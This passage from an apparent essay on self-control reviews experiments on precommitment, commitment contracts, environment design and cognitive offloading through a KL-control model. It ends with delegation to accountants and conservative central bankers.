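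Raio and Glimcher had hungry dieters repeatedly bid up to $10 to replace a very tempting food with a less tempting one for the next half hour. Each bid had a 2 per cent chance of being entered in an auction in which the best strategy was to bid one's true value. A $15 penalty for eating the tempting food raised the average bid from $1.57 among 32 dieters to $2.85 among 34 others. Under present bias, the penalty should have lowered bids. Nobody ate the food when the penalty applied, so a present-biased person who foresaw this would have had no reason to pay for its removal. In the other two models, a penalty for giving in can increase what a person will pay to remove the temptation.

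The bids may also have been higher because people worried that they would eat the food and lose the $15, although nobody did. Someone who thought they had a 19 per cent chance of eating it would pay $2.85 just to protect the $15. Toussaert's experiment is stronger on this point because it measured what people expected to do.

In a third group of 31, Raio and Glimcher induced stress by having the dieters hold a forearm in ice water for three minutes, and the average bid was $3.38. This is what the KL model predicts if stress raises λ. A higher λ should also produce more lapses, but 23 per cent of the stressed dieters ate the food, compared with 22 per cent of the first group. A fourth group, which had both the ice water and the $15 penalty, bid $2.74, no more than the group with the penalty alone. The ice water did not raise the fourth group's levels of the stress hormone cortisol, so this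 result is weak evidence either way. The main evidence for an effect of stress is a comparison between two groups of about thirty people, whom Raio and Glimcher recruited for separate studies.

On average, the dieters' bids did not rise over the half hour of exposure. If resisting drew on a limited store of willpower, they should have bid more as it ran down, so a constant λ fits the bids better, at least over thirty minutes. In a fifth study, 16 dieters bid before any food appeared. They offered $1.16 to avoid a mildly tempting food, $2.99 to avoid a moderately tempting one and $4.96 to avoid a highly tempting one. They also bid more to avoid longer exposure.

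In the groups without a penalty, the dieters who ate the food had bid more than those who did not. Toussaert's results, if anything, showed the opposite: among the 43, those most confident of resisting would pay the most, after allowing for their curiosity. The KL model can produce either pattern. If people differ mainly in the strength of their habits, those with stronger habits will lapse more often and pay more. If they differ mainly in how much they value restraint, those who value it more will pay more and lapse less. So researchers can't use the correlation between bids and lapses to test the model unless they measure habits or values separately.

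### What happens when the option disappears

*Restricting Temptations* (Crockett, Braams et al., 2013) compared precommitment with resisting temptation directly, in 58 men in Cambridge and another 20 in a brain scanner in Amsterdam. The rewards were erotic pictures, which each man had rated beforehand. On every trial he could see a mildly enjoyable picture at once or wait about 4, 7 or 10 seconds for a more enjoyable one. All trials took the same time, so choosing the early picture didn't end the experiment any sooner.

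In the willpower task, the early picture stayed available throughout the wait, while in the precommitment task the men could remove that option beforehand. In the opt-out task they could choose the later picture but change their minds while waiting, and in the choice task they made one final decision at the start. Both groups got the better picture more often with precommitment than in the willpower or opt-out tasks. The advantage over the choice task was less consistent, reaching significance only in Cambridge, which makes sense because a final decision at the start is also binding.

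Men who gave in more often in the willpower task gained more from precommitment, with correlations of 0.62 in Cambridge and 0.50 in Amsterdam. Part of each correlation comes from how Crockett and colleagues calculated the gain. They took each man's success in the precommitment task and subtracted his average success in the other three tasks, one of which was the willpower task. A man who did badly in the willpower task by chance would therefore appear both impulsive and helped by precommitment.

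The researchers compared scans of the men waiting with the early picture available and waiting without it. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and two other regions that earlier research had linked to inhibiting impulses were more active when the picture was available. A different region, the lateral frontopolar cortex at the front of the brain, was active when the men chose to precommit but showed no reliable response when they were resisting. If the activity in the inhibitory regions reflects effort, removing the option does reduce effort, as the KL model assumes. But brain activity can't be converted into units of reward, so the scans can't show how much reward that reduction is worth.

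In *Conquering the inner couch potato*, Studer, Koch and colleagues (2018) gave 59 men a version of this waiting task and a new one in which the better picture required two, four or six hard squeezes of a handgrip. The men precommitted about half the time in both tasks, and having the option helped a little. In the squeezing task, they got the better picture on 83 per cent of trials when they could precommit and 79 per cent when they couldn't. In the waiting task, the figures were 77 and 71 per cent. But when they chose the better picture without precommitting, they abandoned it on only 0.5 per cent of the squeezing trials and 1.7 per cent of the waiting trials, so they almost never needed protection from a change of mind.

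Studer and colleagues fitted two models to these choices. In the willpower model, precommitting is most valuable when the easy picture is likely to win despite the person's efforts to suppress its appeal. In the rival model, its value is

value of the better picture − value of the easy picture

and people precommit to whatever they already want, in order to stop the alternative from sapping their motivation. The rival model fitted better in both tasks. The men precommitted more when the better picture required fewer squeezes or less waiting, and the willpower model predicted the opposite. Studer and colleagues concluded that precommitment works by removing opportunity costs, meaning the pull of what one could have instead.

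The data support the first half of that argument better than the second. They show that people bind themselves even when they would almost certainly have held out, which is hard to explain by fear of failure. But the winning formula measures how strongly someone prefers the better picture. The opportunity cost that precommitment removes would be the value of the easy picture, and in the formula a higher value for that picture makes precommitting less attractive. Gul and Pesendorfer's model and the KL model also imply that removing a temptation becomes more valuable, up to a ceiling, as the preference for the other option grows. Studer and colleagues tested neither model. Precommitting was also free in their tasks, so a man who had already decided to squeeze lost nothing by pressing the button.

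### What take-up of a contract shows

Outside the laboratory, researchers usually offer people a contract and count how many sign. Carrera and colleagues offered several to 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. Members could choose between $80 for certain and $80 only if they visited at least 8 times in the next four weeks, and made the same choice for 12 and 16 visits. The conditional payment could never leave them with more money, so choosing it was purely a commitment. For 8 visits, 64 per cent chose it, as did 49 per cent for 12 and 32 per cent for 16. Members randomly given the 12-visit contract went 3.5 more times on average.

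Carrera and colleagues also found reason to doubt that results like these show that people know about their self-control problems and want help with them. They offered members $80 on condition that they visited *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27 and 34 per cent took those contracts, and about half of the people who signed up to go more often also signed up to go less often. Someone using a contract to control their behaviour has no reason to want both. The researchers found that neither confusion between the two offers nor inattention explained the pattern. Members who expected to go well above the limit without payment were almost as likely to take the "fewer" contracts as those who expected to stay below it.

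Their explanation is that people make mistakes when they evaluate complicated offers, and some like to say yes. Even unbiased mistakes inflate demand for something that few people want. If 5 per cent of people want a contract and everyone chooses wrongly one time in ten, 4.5 per cent will take it on purpose and 9.5 per cent by accident, for a total of 14 per cent. People who make more mistakes will take more contracts of both kinds, which would explain why the same members tended to accept both.

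A better measure of whether people want to change their behaviour is how much they will pay for an ordinary incentive. Someone who expects to go to the gym eight times should value an extra dollar per visit at about $8. If they value it at more than that, they must also like that it will get them to go more often. By this measure, members valued each additional visit at $1.78 on average, which means many of them were partly aware of the problem. But how much members valued additional visits was almost unrelated to whether they took the contracts. When the researchers showed some members their past attendance and told them that members tend to overestimate how often they will go, this value rose and demand for the "more visits" contracts fell.

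Signing a commitment contract is therefore weak evidence of a self-control problem unless the researcher knows something else about the person. Toussaert had rankings, predictions and actual behaviour for the same people, and these agreed. Signing also seems to be better evidence when people have experience with the contracts. Carrera and colleagues cite a study of data-entry workers by Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan, in which demand for commitment matched signs of a self-control problem only after the workers had tried the contracts repeatedly. Of the 33 studies of commitment contracts that Carrera and colleagues reviewed, 17 mentioned possible confounding explanations for take-up, and only eight discussed them in depth.

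Unlike the laboratory experiments, the gym contracts also leave the temptation in place. Dieters who win the auction have the tempting food taken away, but gym members who sign a contract still have to get off the sofa. Like a fine for eating the snack, the contract leaves the old habit as strong as before. Poor results from penalty contracts therefore don't show that people would gain little from having a temptation removed, and the popularity of such contracts is not evidence for the KL model.

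### When binding oneself does harm

Strotz thought the real puzzle was why people don't precommit more often. His answer was that they don't know exactly what they will want or what opportunities they will have, so they will give something up to keep their options open.

A simple case shows how quickly this can outweigh the benefit. Suppose that a gym visit has later benefits worth 0.8, and that its burden in time and discomfort is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A visit is then worth making on 80 per cent of days. Someone with a β of 0.8 will go only when the burden is below 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and gets an average value of 0.307 per day. A fine of 0.45 for staying away would make them go every day, which is worth an average of 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.300. The fine gets them there on days when they would have been lazy, but also on days when they are ill. Smaller fines are worse, because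 the person sometimes stays at home and pays. Carrera and colleagues show that, with burdens spread evenly like this, no fine of any size would appeal to people who believe their β is 0.8 or higher if, on at least a fifth of days, a visit isn't worth making.

By their estimates, the average gym member has a β of 0.55 but thinks it is 0.84. People who took the contracts for 8, 12 and 16 visits were worse off by the equivalent of about $8, $19 and $11 respectively. Paying every member a small amount per visit would have raised attendance by the same amount more efficiently, partly because someone who misses a few visits loses only a few small payments.

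A penalty can also be too weak, and partial self-knowledge can then leave a person worse off than none. The present-biased person who gets 7 units of pleasure from the snack and 12 of later harm needs a fine of at least 0.73 to refuse it when β is 0.55. If they believe that their β is 0.57, they will expect to give in without a fine but think that any fine above 0.28 is enough. They might therefore choose 0.5, eat the snack anyway and pay the fine on top of the harm. Someone who believed that their β was 0.6 would see no need for a fine, so they would eat the snack and suffer only the harm.

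In *When Commitment Fails*, John (2018) found what looks like this mistake in a savings experiment with 913 people on low incomes in the Philippines. Everyone drew up a plan to save for an upcoming expense and received an ordinary bank account. A randomly chosen half could also open an account that required regular deposits and charged a penalty for default, which they set themselves and which went to charity. Of the people offered this account, 27 per cent accepted, and 55 per cent of these defaulted. The defaulters lost between 150 and 300 pesos, about a day's wage.

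Bad luck doesn't explain the defaults very well. Unexpected bills and lost income would have caused defaults throughout the savings period, but most clients either completed the plan or stopped depositing right after opening the account. John also estimated how well people understood their own inconsistency, by combining a measure of how much their choices changed over time with a measure of how tempted they felt. People who understood it better were less likely to open the account, but those who did open it chose larger penalties and defaulted less. This supports the idea that many clients set penalties too small to work, though John offers it as a possible explanation and the evidence is correlational.

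By the date of their savings goal, people offered the account had on average 429 pesos more in the bank than the control group, whose members had saved an average of 27. The clients who completed their plans accounted for the gain, and most of those who opened the account lost money. Another quarter of the sample could open an account that locked their savings until they reached a chosen date or amount. More people accepted this offer (42 per cent), but 79 per cent of them never made another deposit. Some of them had chosen a target amount, so they could not withdraw even their opening balance.

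John's review of other experiments found that often fewer than half of the people who signed up followed through. In one, smokers deposited money that they would lose if they failed a nicotine test after six months. The offer raised the rate of quitting by three percentage points, but 66 per cent of those who signed up failed the test and lost their savings, an average of 277 pesos. The data-entry workers, who had large stakes and had set themselves modest targets, were an exception. A smoker who failed the test may still have benefited from cutting down, so failure doesn't always mean that signing up was a mistake. The benefit is harder to see for clients who paid a penalty and saved nothing.

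Removing the option avoids these penalties, because there is nothing left to default on. It can still leave people worse off if circumstances change, and it requires them to know in advance what they will want to avoid. Binding oneself also isn't always prudent. Strotz points out that buying on credit is a precommitment, since it obliges a later self to pay for today's pleasure.

All these calculations measure harm by the preferences of the person who makes the plan. Carrera and colleagues count a missed gym visit as a loss by the member's long-run standard, which leaves out the extra weight the member gives to comfort on the day. Strotz doubted that there was a neutral standard. He compared a person over time to a family of brothers who take turns controlling an estate, each with his own favourites. Schelling usually sides with the self who sets the alarm clock, but admits he is biased because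 he writes only when he is awake, so the self who would rather stay in bed has no say.

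## Environment design: making the wanted action the easy one

Locks remove options and penalties discourage them, which can do harm when circumstances change. Environment design leaves the options open and makes the wanted action easier or more likely. In *Willpower doesn't work. This does* (2025), an essay for Knowledge at Wharton, the psychologist Angela Duckworth gives the example of Alistair Brownlee, who has won two Olympic gold medals in the triathlon. He has dry shoes waiting at the door before a workout, and he chose a first house near his running trails and swimming pools.

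Changing a person's surroundings can help in two ways. Some changes affect which response the person's habits produce, by putting a cue in view or an object within reach. Others save the person from having to remember or work something out, as a shopping list does. Many arrangements do both. In *The Intelligent Use of Space*, Kirsh (1995) describes leaving a roll of film by the front door, which reminds him to get it developed and also puts it where he can pick it up. The KL model covers only part of this, because it penalizes going against a habit but not remembering or calculating.

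### Acting before the impulse grows

*Situational Strategies for Self-Control* (Duckworth, Gendler and Gross, 2016) sorts methods of self-control by when they interrupt a developing impulse. A person enters a situation, notices some part of it, judges what it offers and feels an urge to act. A student with an essay to finish can step in at five points. She can go to the library without her phone (situation selection), or stay at home and put the phone in a drawer (situation modification). If the phone is on the desk, she can keep her eyes on the page, or tell herself that the messages will be just as interesting in an hour. As a last resort, she can suppress the urge to pick it up. Psychologists call the first two methods situational and the other three, which take place in the head, intrapsychic.

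Duckworth, Gendler and Gross argue that acting earlier should take less effort because impulses tend to grow. Each response changes the situation, which then prompts the next response. *Working from home during the COVID‐19 crisis* illustrates this with an employee at the dining table who notices the sofa, decides that rest is important and lies down. Once the employee is comfortable, the urge to stay there is stronger than the urge to lie down was.

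Acting early is often better in the KL model too, even if impulses don't grow over time. One of Duckworth, Gendler and Gross's examples is a partygoer who sits far from the drinks. Suppose that by default she is equally likely to take a near or a far seat, and then refuses a drink 90 per cent of the time in the far seat and 10 per cent in the near one. She wants to be certain of refusing, and λ is 1. If she leaves the choice of seat to her default and relies on restraint, the KL penalty is 0.11 in the far seat and 2.30 in the near one, or 1.20 on average. If she always takes the far seat, the penalty is 0.69 for choosing it and 0.11 for refusing there, a total of 0.80. The lowest total is 0.69, which she gets by taking the far seat nine times in ten and always refusing. As with the snack in the shop, acting early helps here only because it changes what she would later do by default.

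Children seem to work out at around school age that a treat is easier to resist when it is out of sight. Character Lab's *Situation modification* describes experiments in which most four-year-olds waiting for a bigger treat preferred to keep the marshmallows in sight, whereas children two years older preferred to cover them.

### What happens when people try it

People with good self-control seem to spend little time resisting temptation. Wenzel et al. (2026), in *Beyond resistance*, used people's reports from daily life and found that those high in self-control had fewer conflicts between their desires and their goals. They could be arranging their lives to avoid temptation, but weaker cravings or quieter homes would also explain the result. Wenzel et al. leave open whether people avoid temptation on purpose or as a by-product of good planning.

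The evidence on phones has the same weakness. Duckworth and her colleagues asked thousands of teenagers where they kept their phones while studying, and those who kept them farther away got better grades. As she noted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021), this is only a correlation, and a keen student might both move the phone and study harder. In *Self-control and SAT outcomes*, Baldwin, Haimovitz and colleagues (2022) surveyed 5,563 American high school students about how they got themselves to study for a college admission exam, then repeated the survey with 14,259 more. Students who used strategies other than willpower practised for longer and scored higher, and the extra practice accounted for the whole difference in scores. The study took earlier test results into account, which makes it less likely that these students scored higher just because they were more able, but they may still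 have cared more about the exam.

Experiments can rule this out. *Beyond Willpower*, by Duckworth, Laibson and Milkman, describes two, one with high school students and one with college students, in groups of about 50. The researchers told some students to remove temptations from sight, told others to use willpower, and gave the rest no strategy. A week later, the students who had changed their surroundings reported more success with their study goals than either of the other groups, partly because they had felt less tempted. But the experiments lasted only a week and relied on students' own reports of their progress.

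A newer trial gives a reason to worry about that measure. Seffen, König and Dohle (2026), in *Self‐control strategies to reduce meat consumption*, randomly assigned 156 German students who wanted to eat less meat to four groups. For three weeks, one group got a daily tip about situations, such as choosing a restaurant with good vegetarian dishes. A second group got tips about attention, thoughts or willpower, a third got both kinds on alternate days, and the control group got no tips. Everyone kept a diary of the meat they ate.

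All four groups ate less meat, and the share of main meals without meat rose from 59 to 72 per cent. Meat per meal fell by 18.7 grams with situational tips, 14.3 with intrapsychic tips, 20.8 with both and 16.7 with no tips. None of the planned comparisons between groups showed a credible difference in the total, although meat-free meals rose somewhat more among students who got tips. Yet the situational group rated its tips as more helpful than the intrapsychic group did, and felt it had made more progress. If people who rearrange their surroundings feel more successful without behaving very differently, the two earlier experiments may have overstated the benefit.

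However, the meat trial doesn't show that the two kinds of strategy are equally good. Seffen and her colleagues had hoped for 252 participants, and their estimate of the difference ranges from a 13-gram advantage for situational tips to a 4-gram disadvantage. A 13-gram advantage would be large, given that the average fall was under 20 grams. They also recorded whether students opened the tips, but not whether they followed them. The diary may have caused much of the fall in every group, since tracking what one eats is itself a good way to change it.

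Lopez, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Training self-regulation to promote healthy eating*, trained 360 people either to change their surroundings or to think differently about food. Both kinds of training generally helped, compared with none. Seffen and colleagues point out that this experiment also did not support "earlier is better". They suspect that the student experiments favoured the situational method because they compared it with sheer willpower, which is hardly a strategy.

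For the KL model, though, the right comparison is between changing the surroundings and using sheer willpower. The model predicts that a change of surroundings can save the effort of overriding a habit. It doesn't predict whether moving the phone works better than looking away from it, because looking away also changes what the person is likely to do next.

### Advice and arrangements

These experiments only advised people on what to do. Arrangements put in place by someone else have had larger effects. For example, employers can enrol new staff in a retirement savings plan automatically and let them opt out. In a study by Madrian and Shea, cited by Duckworth and colleagues, automatic enrolment raised participation from 37 to 86 per cent among employees with 3 to 15 months' service.

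In the KL formula, the odds of choosing one option over another are the default odds multiplied by exp(v/λ), where v is how much better the first option is. Automatic enrolment raised the odds of taking part from about 0.6 to about 6. If employees thought no better of the plan than before, their default odds must have risen about tenfold. This estimate treats the workforce as one typical employee. Some people may also have taken automatic enrolment as a recommendation, in which case v rose too.

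*Can classroom cell phone bans boost grades*, from Knowledge at Wharton, describes a randomized trial by Sungu, Choudhury and Bjerre-Nielsen with nearly 17,000 college students. For a semester, staff collected phones at the start of some classes, and grades in those classes rose. Students whose phones were collected became more supportive of such bans, according to the University of Maine at Presque Isle's *Removing Phones from Classrooms Improves Academic Performance*. Collecting phones removes the option of using them during class, so it is close to precommitment with the college as enforcer.

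Pupils who can't use their phones may turn to other distractions. Lila DiMasi, who works on Duckworth's research into school phone rules, told The Daily Pennsylvanian (2026) that the stricter a school's policy is, the more its pupils misuse their laptops. This is a correlation, and it may arise because schools with more distracted pupils adopt stricter rules.

### Two weeks without mobile internet

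In *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025) asked 467 participants to install the Freedom app themselves and use it to block all internet access on their phones for two weeks, while calls and text messages still worked. The app tracked whether the block was on (Hersko, *Two-week smartphone internet block unlocks health benefits, study finds*). Participants could turn the block off or go online with a computer, so it was environment design rather than a lock. A second group started its block two weeks later and served as a comparison until then.

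All the participants had agreed to take part, but only 57 per cent installed the app and only a quarter completed the full two weeks, according to the McCombs School of Business' *To Be Happier, Take a Vacation … From Your Smartphone*. When Duckworth tells students that willpower is overrated, one of them always objects that changing a situation takes willpower, and she concedes the point. Making the change may take little self-control compared with what it saves, as it did in the shop, but many people evidently don't make it.

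Blocking the internet improved well-being, mental health and the ability to sustain attention. Healio's *Blocking internet on mobile devices improves well-being, mental health* (2025) reports that people who complied only in part also improved, though by less. The journalist Pamela Ferdinand notes that those who kept the block on for at least ten days already had better mental health and attention before the trial began. The difference may therefore not be a dose effect. Participants also knew that the study was about phones, which could have affected how they rated themselves.

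*Blocking internet on mobile devices for two weeks improves subjective well-being* reports that 91 per cent of participants improved on at least one of the three outcomes. The average changes are better evidence than this widely repeated figure, because 87.5 per cent of people would improve on at least one outcome by chance if each outcome were equally likely to go up or down and the three were independent.

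The trial also shows how quickly an arrangement can lose its effect. Among people who sent in screenshots from their iPhones, Castelo and colleagues found that average screen time fell from 314 minutes a day to 161 during the block, then rose to 265 afterward, so about a third of the reduction remained. Duckworth and colleagues describe another experiment, in which people could listen to gripping audiobooks only while exercising. They exercised more for several weeks, but the benefit apparently ended when the gym closed for Thanksgiving, possibly because they had lost interest in the books.

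### Putting memory and computation into the room

In the experiments so far, people mostly knew what they ought to do and had trouble doing it. Kirsh studied people who had no such conflict and still rearranged their surroundings. One cook he filmed had to spread slices of tomato, mushroom and pepper evenly around a large oval platter she had never used. She laid each vegetable out in its own row and watched the rows shrink as she worked, rather than counting the slices and measuring the rim. People judge length more accurately than the size of a heap, so the rows let her see at a glance whether the tomatoes would run out early.

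Kirsh distinguishes cues, which affect what a person notices or considers, from constraints, which affect what they can physically do. He also proposes testing whether an arrangement is purely informational by imagining an oracle that instantly answers any question about what to do next or where things are. If asking the oracle would work just as well, the arrangement only saves thought. The oracle could replace the cook's neat rows, for example, but not the physical work of slicing the tomatoes.

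The test works for people who do what they know to be best. Kirsh's examples of informational arrangements include dieters who keep certain foods in the pantry instead of the fridge, but an oracle would be of little use to them because they already know they shouldn't eat the cake. Hiding it helps because it makes them less likely to think of it, which changes their default behaviour. The test therefore also separates two ways in which surroundings help, since an oracle could replace a list but couldn't spare people the effort of overriding a habit.

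Layout can make a long task much simpler. Kirsh washes vegetables by the sink and chops them by the board, so he can tell from a tomato's position what to do with it and rarely has to consult a plan. If a task has eight steps with three possible actions at each, there are 6,561 sequences to consider. If the layout makes the right action obvious each time, there are only eight easy choices. Kirsh doubts that this calculation shows how much effort the layout really saves, because hardly anyone searches through every sequence before starting.

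People do this quickly when they play the computer game Tetris. Shapes fall from the top of the screen, and the player turns them and fits them together at the bottom. Kirsh and Maglio found that players made a burst of rotations about 0.8 to 1 second after a shape appeared, while they were still deciding where to put it. Turning a shape mentally took 1 to 1.8 seconds, while turning it on the screen could take 0.2 seconds. Kirsh argues that players turn the shape to see how it would look because that is faster than imagining it. The timing fits this explanation, but players would also make extra rotations if they started one move and then thought of a better one.

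The KL model does not count this saving. Its formula takes the value of each action as given, so an agent never has to work out where the shape fits, and the penalty is the same whether finding the answer took a second or an hour. Rearranging a room can therefore save someone a lot of thought without reducing their KL penalty.

*Adapting the Environment Instead of Oneself* (Kirsh, 1996) treats a task as a network of states joined by actions. A person can change the network, by removing a choice or altering what an action leads to, or can leave it as it is and make it easier to think about. Hammond, Converse and Grass (1995) studied one way of changing the network, which they called stabilization. They proposed an agent that changes its environment to suit itself, whereas designers usually build an agent for a particular environment or give it the ability to learn. In Kirsh's summary, such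 agents keep restoring the world to states they already have methods for, so they face less uncertainty and their plans can cover fewer contingencies.

A cook who always returns the knife to the same drawer can reach for it without looking. In the KL model, the default action stays the right one, so the cook doesn't have to override it. This also fits Piray and Daw's explanation of the control cost, in which the brain saves computation by planning with a stored map, since the map stays useful for longer if the things on it don't move. But the cook has to put the knife back every time, and a plan that depends on the drawer fails if a guest puts the knife somewhere else.

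### Do people set too many reminders?

In *Cognitive Offloading*, Risko and Gilbert (2016) define offloading as physical action that reduces the mental demands of a task, such as writing a list or tilting one's head to read a sideways label. They argue that people decide whether to offload partly based on how good they believe their memory is, and this belief can be wrong.

In *Optimal Use of Reminders*, Gilbert and colleagues (2020) tested whether people rely on reminders too much. Participants dragged numbered circles to the bottom of a screen in order, but had to remember to take a few special circles to a different edge. They could give themselves a reminder by moving a special circle next to its edge at the start. Each special circle handled correctly earned 10 points if they relied on memory, and fewer if they used reminders. The researchers varied the smaller reward to find the number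 of points at which each person switched between memory and reminders.

Suppose someone gets 60 per cent of the special circles right from memory and 95 per cent with reminders. If each correct circle earns 10 points from memory, they average 6 points per circle, so reminders are worth using only if each correct circle earns more than 6/0.95, or about 6.3 points, with them. On average, participants chose reminders for fewer points than their own accuracy justified. This bias was related to underconfidence in their memory.

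Underconfidence is probably not the whole explanation. In *Excessive use of reminders* (2020), Sachdeva and Gilbert paid one group according to its score and another a flat fee. Payment by score reduced the bias but did not eliminate it, which suggests that people also use reminders to avoid the effort of remembering. If so, a person who gives up half a point to avoid unpleasant effort is not necessarily acting against their own interests, even though they score lower. The same applies to Liu's participants, who simplified their choices more than the time saved could justify.

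### Is a practised habit a changed environment?

Suppose someone puts her running shoes by the door every night, and after a year she runs most mornings. She may run because her surroundings have changed, because her default policy has changed, or both. One test is to put the shoes back in the cupboard. If she fetches them without thinking, her default has changed.

If she stops running, the answer is less clear. A default policy gives separate probabilities for each situation, so she may have acquired a strong habit that only the sight of the shoes triggers. A second test is to put a pair of shoes by the door of someone who has never run. If that person ignores them, the shoes alone are not enough, and a year of practice has changed how the runner responds to them. A practised habit is therefore a changed default, even if it depends on a cue, while putting out the cue is environment design.

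The data on screen time fit this distinction. When the block ended, participants had their old surroundings back, and about two thirds of the reduction disappeared. The remaining third could be a new default or a resolution that hadn't yet worn off. In the meat trial, all groups were still eating less meat a month after the tips had stopped, and they described eating it as less automatic than before. But they had resumed the diary for that final week, so their surroundings had not fully returned to normal.

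Changing the surroundings may also work less well against strong habits than the KL model implies. In *Can't control yourself*, Quinn, Pascoe and colleagues (2010) had people keep diaries of how they tried to stop themselves from doing things. Removing themselves from the situation helped with temptations but not with strong habits. Vigilant monitoring, which means thinking "don't do it" and watching for slips, did help with strong habits, although the model gives this kind of direct override its largest penalty when a habit is strong. One possible reason is that people often notice a habit only once they have begun to act on it, when it is too late to avoid the situation. Participants also chose their own strategies, so the diaries can't show whether rearranging the room the day before would have helped. In a follow-up experiment, monitoring helped people override a habit but didn't weaken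 the habit itself.

Psychologists disagree about whether habits are ever independent of goals. Some argue that even an apparently mindless action serves a goal. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) object that nobody could refute this, since one can always suggest another goal. They also reject the idea that behaviour must be either completely goal-directed or completely unaffected by goals. The KL formula also falls between these extremes, because it multiplies the strength of the habit by a factor that depends on the goal. A runner with a strong enough habit may set off even when she has good reason to rest, but on this account she becomes less likely to go as her reasons for resting get stronger.

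## Delegation: having someone or something else act

Clearing the desk and locking away the television may help someone start on a tax return, but somebody still has to fill it in. That person can be an accountant. Delegation means having another person or a machine choose, act or enforce on one's behalf. Economists call the person who hands something over the principal and the one who takes it on the agent. ("Agent" also means the decision-maker in the KL model, so "delegate" is clearer here.)

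Delegates differ in how much they decide. A friend who hides your chocolate is an enforcer, applying a decision you have already made. An accountant carries out a task, choosing how to reach a goal the client has set. A trustee or an independent central bank has standing authority, and can use its own judgement even when the principal would prefer something else that day. These roles can overlap. A personal trainer plans the workouts and also enforces them by being there while the client does them.

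### Why a delegate can act more cheaply

Delegates have their own default policies, so an action that is hard for the principal may be routine for them. Suppose someone would by default finish a tax return on time one year in twenty. If λ is 1, guaranteeing that they do so has a control cost of ln 20, or 3.00. An accountant who by default finishes 95 per cent of her clients' returns on time can guarantee it at a control cost of 0.05. The client still has to call her. If the client would by default do so three years in ten, guaranteeing the call has a control cost of 1.20, which brings the total for both people to 1.25.

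Now suppose the client asks a brother who dreads forms just as much. The client's own control cost is 1.20, the same as with the accountant, but the brother incurs the full 3.00, for a total of 4.20. Delegating to the accountant reduces the total effort, while delegating to the brother increases it and moves most of it to him.

An enforcer makes a different kind of effort. The friend with the chocolate has no craving to resist, but has to refuse someone they like. If the friend would by default give in to half of all pleas, always refusing incurs a KL penalty of 0.69 nats per plea.

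Delegation also brings costs that don't arise when people act for themselves. They have to find the delegate, explain the job, pay for it and check the result, and they lose something if the delegate wants a different result. Suppose that finding and briefing the accountant costs 1 unit once, that her fee is 1.5 a year, and that she claims fewer deductions than the client would like, which loses another 0.6 a year. If one phone call starts a lasting arrangement, the totals are:

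| Years | Doing the return oneself | Using the accountant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 4.30 |
| 2 | 5.99 | 6.40 |
| 3 | 8.99 | 8.50 |
| 10 | 29.96 | 23.20 |

Using the accountant is worthwhile only from the third year, when the repeated savings have covered the cost of setting up the arrangement.

Checking her work takes self-control too. Suppose that reading the draft carefully would recover the 0.6, but by default the client would read it only one year in five. Making sure to read it would cost 1.61 in self-control, far more than it recovers. The client's best policy is to read the draft in about 31 per cent of years and accept the accountant's caution in the rest. A principal who delegates to save effort will therefore tend to supervise too little to catch every mistake, even if each would be easy to correct.

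### Choosing a delegate who wants something else

The accountant's different aims are a drawback, but in Schelling's case of the late film, the person needs a delegate with different aims. A friend who shares the evening self's wish to have the television on will switch it on, so the person needs a friend who cares only about the morning and will refuse.

Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, applied similar reasoning to central banks. A government can temporarily raise employment by letting prices rise faster than people expected when they agreed their wages and contracts. But people learn to expect this, and the country then has higher inflation with no extra employment. The government would do better to promise low inflation, but once people have signed contracts based on that promise, the government has a reason to break it.

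A simple model with invented numbers shows how a delegate can help. Let employment, measured from its normal level, equal actual inflation minus expected inflation, plus a random shock with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 2. The government would like employment to be 2 points above normal. Whoever sets inflation tries to minimize

(employment − 2)² + w × inflation²

where w is the weight on inflation. With expectations already fixed, the best choice is

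inflation = (expected inflation + 2 − shock)/(1 + w)

People who understand this will expect the average of the right-hand side, which works out at 2/w. Average employment is therefore normal whatever w is, and a larger w means lower inflation. But a larger w also means that the central banker does less to offset shocks, and the fraction w/(1 + w) of each shock reaches employment. If society's own w is 1, its expected loss depends on the central banker's w as follows:

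| Central banker's w | Average inflation | Share of each shock that reaches employment | Society's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as society) | 2.0 | 50% | 10.0 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 75% | 6.9 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 91% | 7.4 |
| Cares only about inflation | 0 | 100% | 8.0 |

Society does best here with a central banker who dislikes inflation about three times as much as society does. Rogoff proved more generally that the ideal delegate puts a large but finite weight on inflation. Economists call such a person a conservative central banker.

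The principal won't always be pleased with this choice. Rogoff's *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems* describes a Congress that sincerely complains about high interest rates, because by then more inflation would help. Congress still reappoints the central banker, because it wants people to expect low inflation next time. This is close to Schelling's two selves, one of whom chooses the friend while the other has to ask the friend for the key.

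A delegate with the wrong aims does most harm in circumstances that nobody planned for. Rogoff's example is a country that suddenly has to prepare for war and would benefit from inflation that reduces the real value of its debts. A central banker who cares only about keeping inflation low would refuse to allow it. Fixed rules have the same weakness. In *Risks to Central-Bank Independence*, Rogoff (2021) argues that it would have been a mistake to write Milton Friedman's rule of constant money growth into the US constitution, because Friedman did not foresee how much payment systems would change. One remedy is an escape clause that suspends the rule after a large enough shock. Rogoff thinks central banks made the 2008 recession deeper and longer by being slow to use one.

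*Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995) disputes the need for this trade-off. A central bank can respond to shocks without creating too much money on average, so it could choose to avoid the extra inflation. In the model above, a central banker who shared society's w but avoided the average inflation of 2 would reduce the expected loss to 6.0, lower than any conservative central banker can achieve. However, this policy is only a resolution, and nothing enforces it.

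Independent central banks were rare in 1985 and are now normal. Inflation has fallen in most of the world since then, though 45 countries still had rates above 40 per cent in 1992. Rogoff attributes most of the fall to central-bank independence and a smaller share to cheap Chinese imports and computers, based on when different countries brought inflation down. But he is defending his own idea, and timing alone can't rule out that countries made their central banks independent after voters had already turned against inflation. If so, that shift in opinion might have lowered inflation without a new institution.

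### When the principal can take it back

A delegate who obeys every new order can't hold the principal to an earlier decision. The friend who holds the key to the snack cupboard, for example, doesn't help if they hand it over whenever asked. But a delegate who ignores new orders may keep pursuing the wrong thing after the principal has changed their mind.

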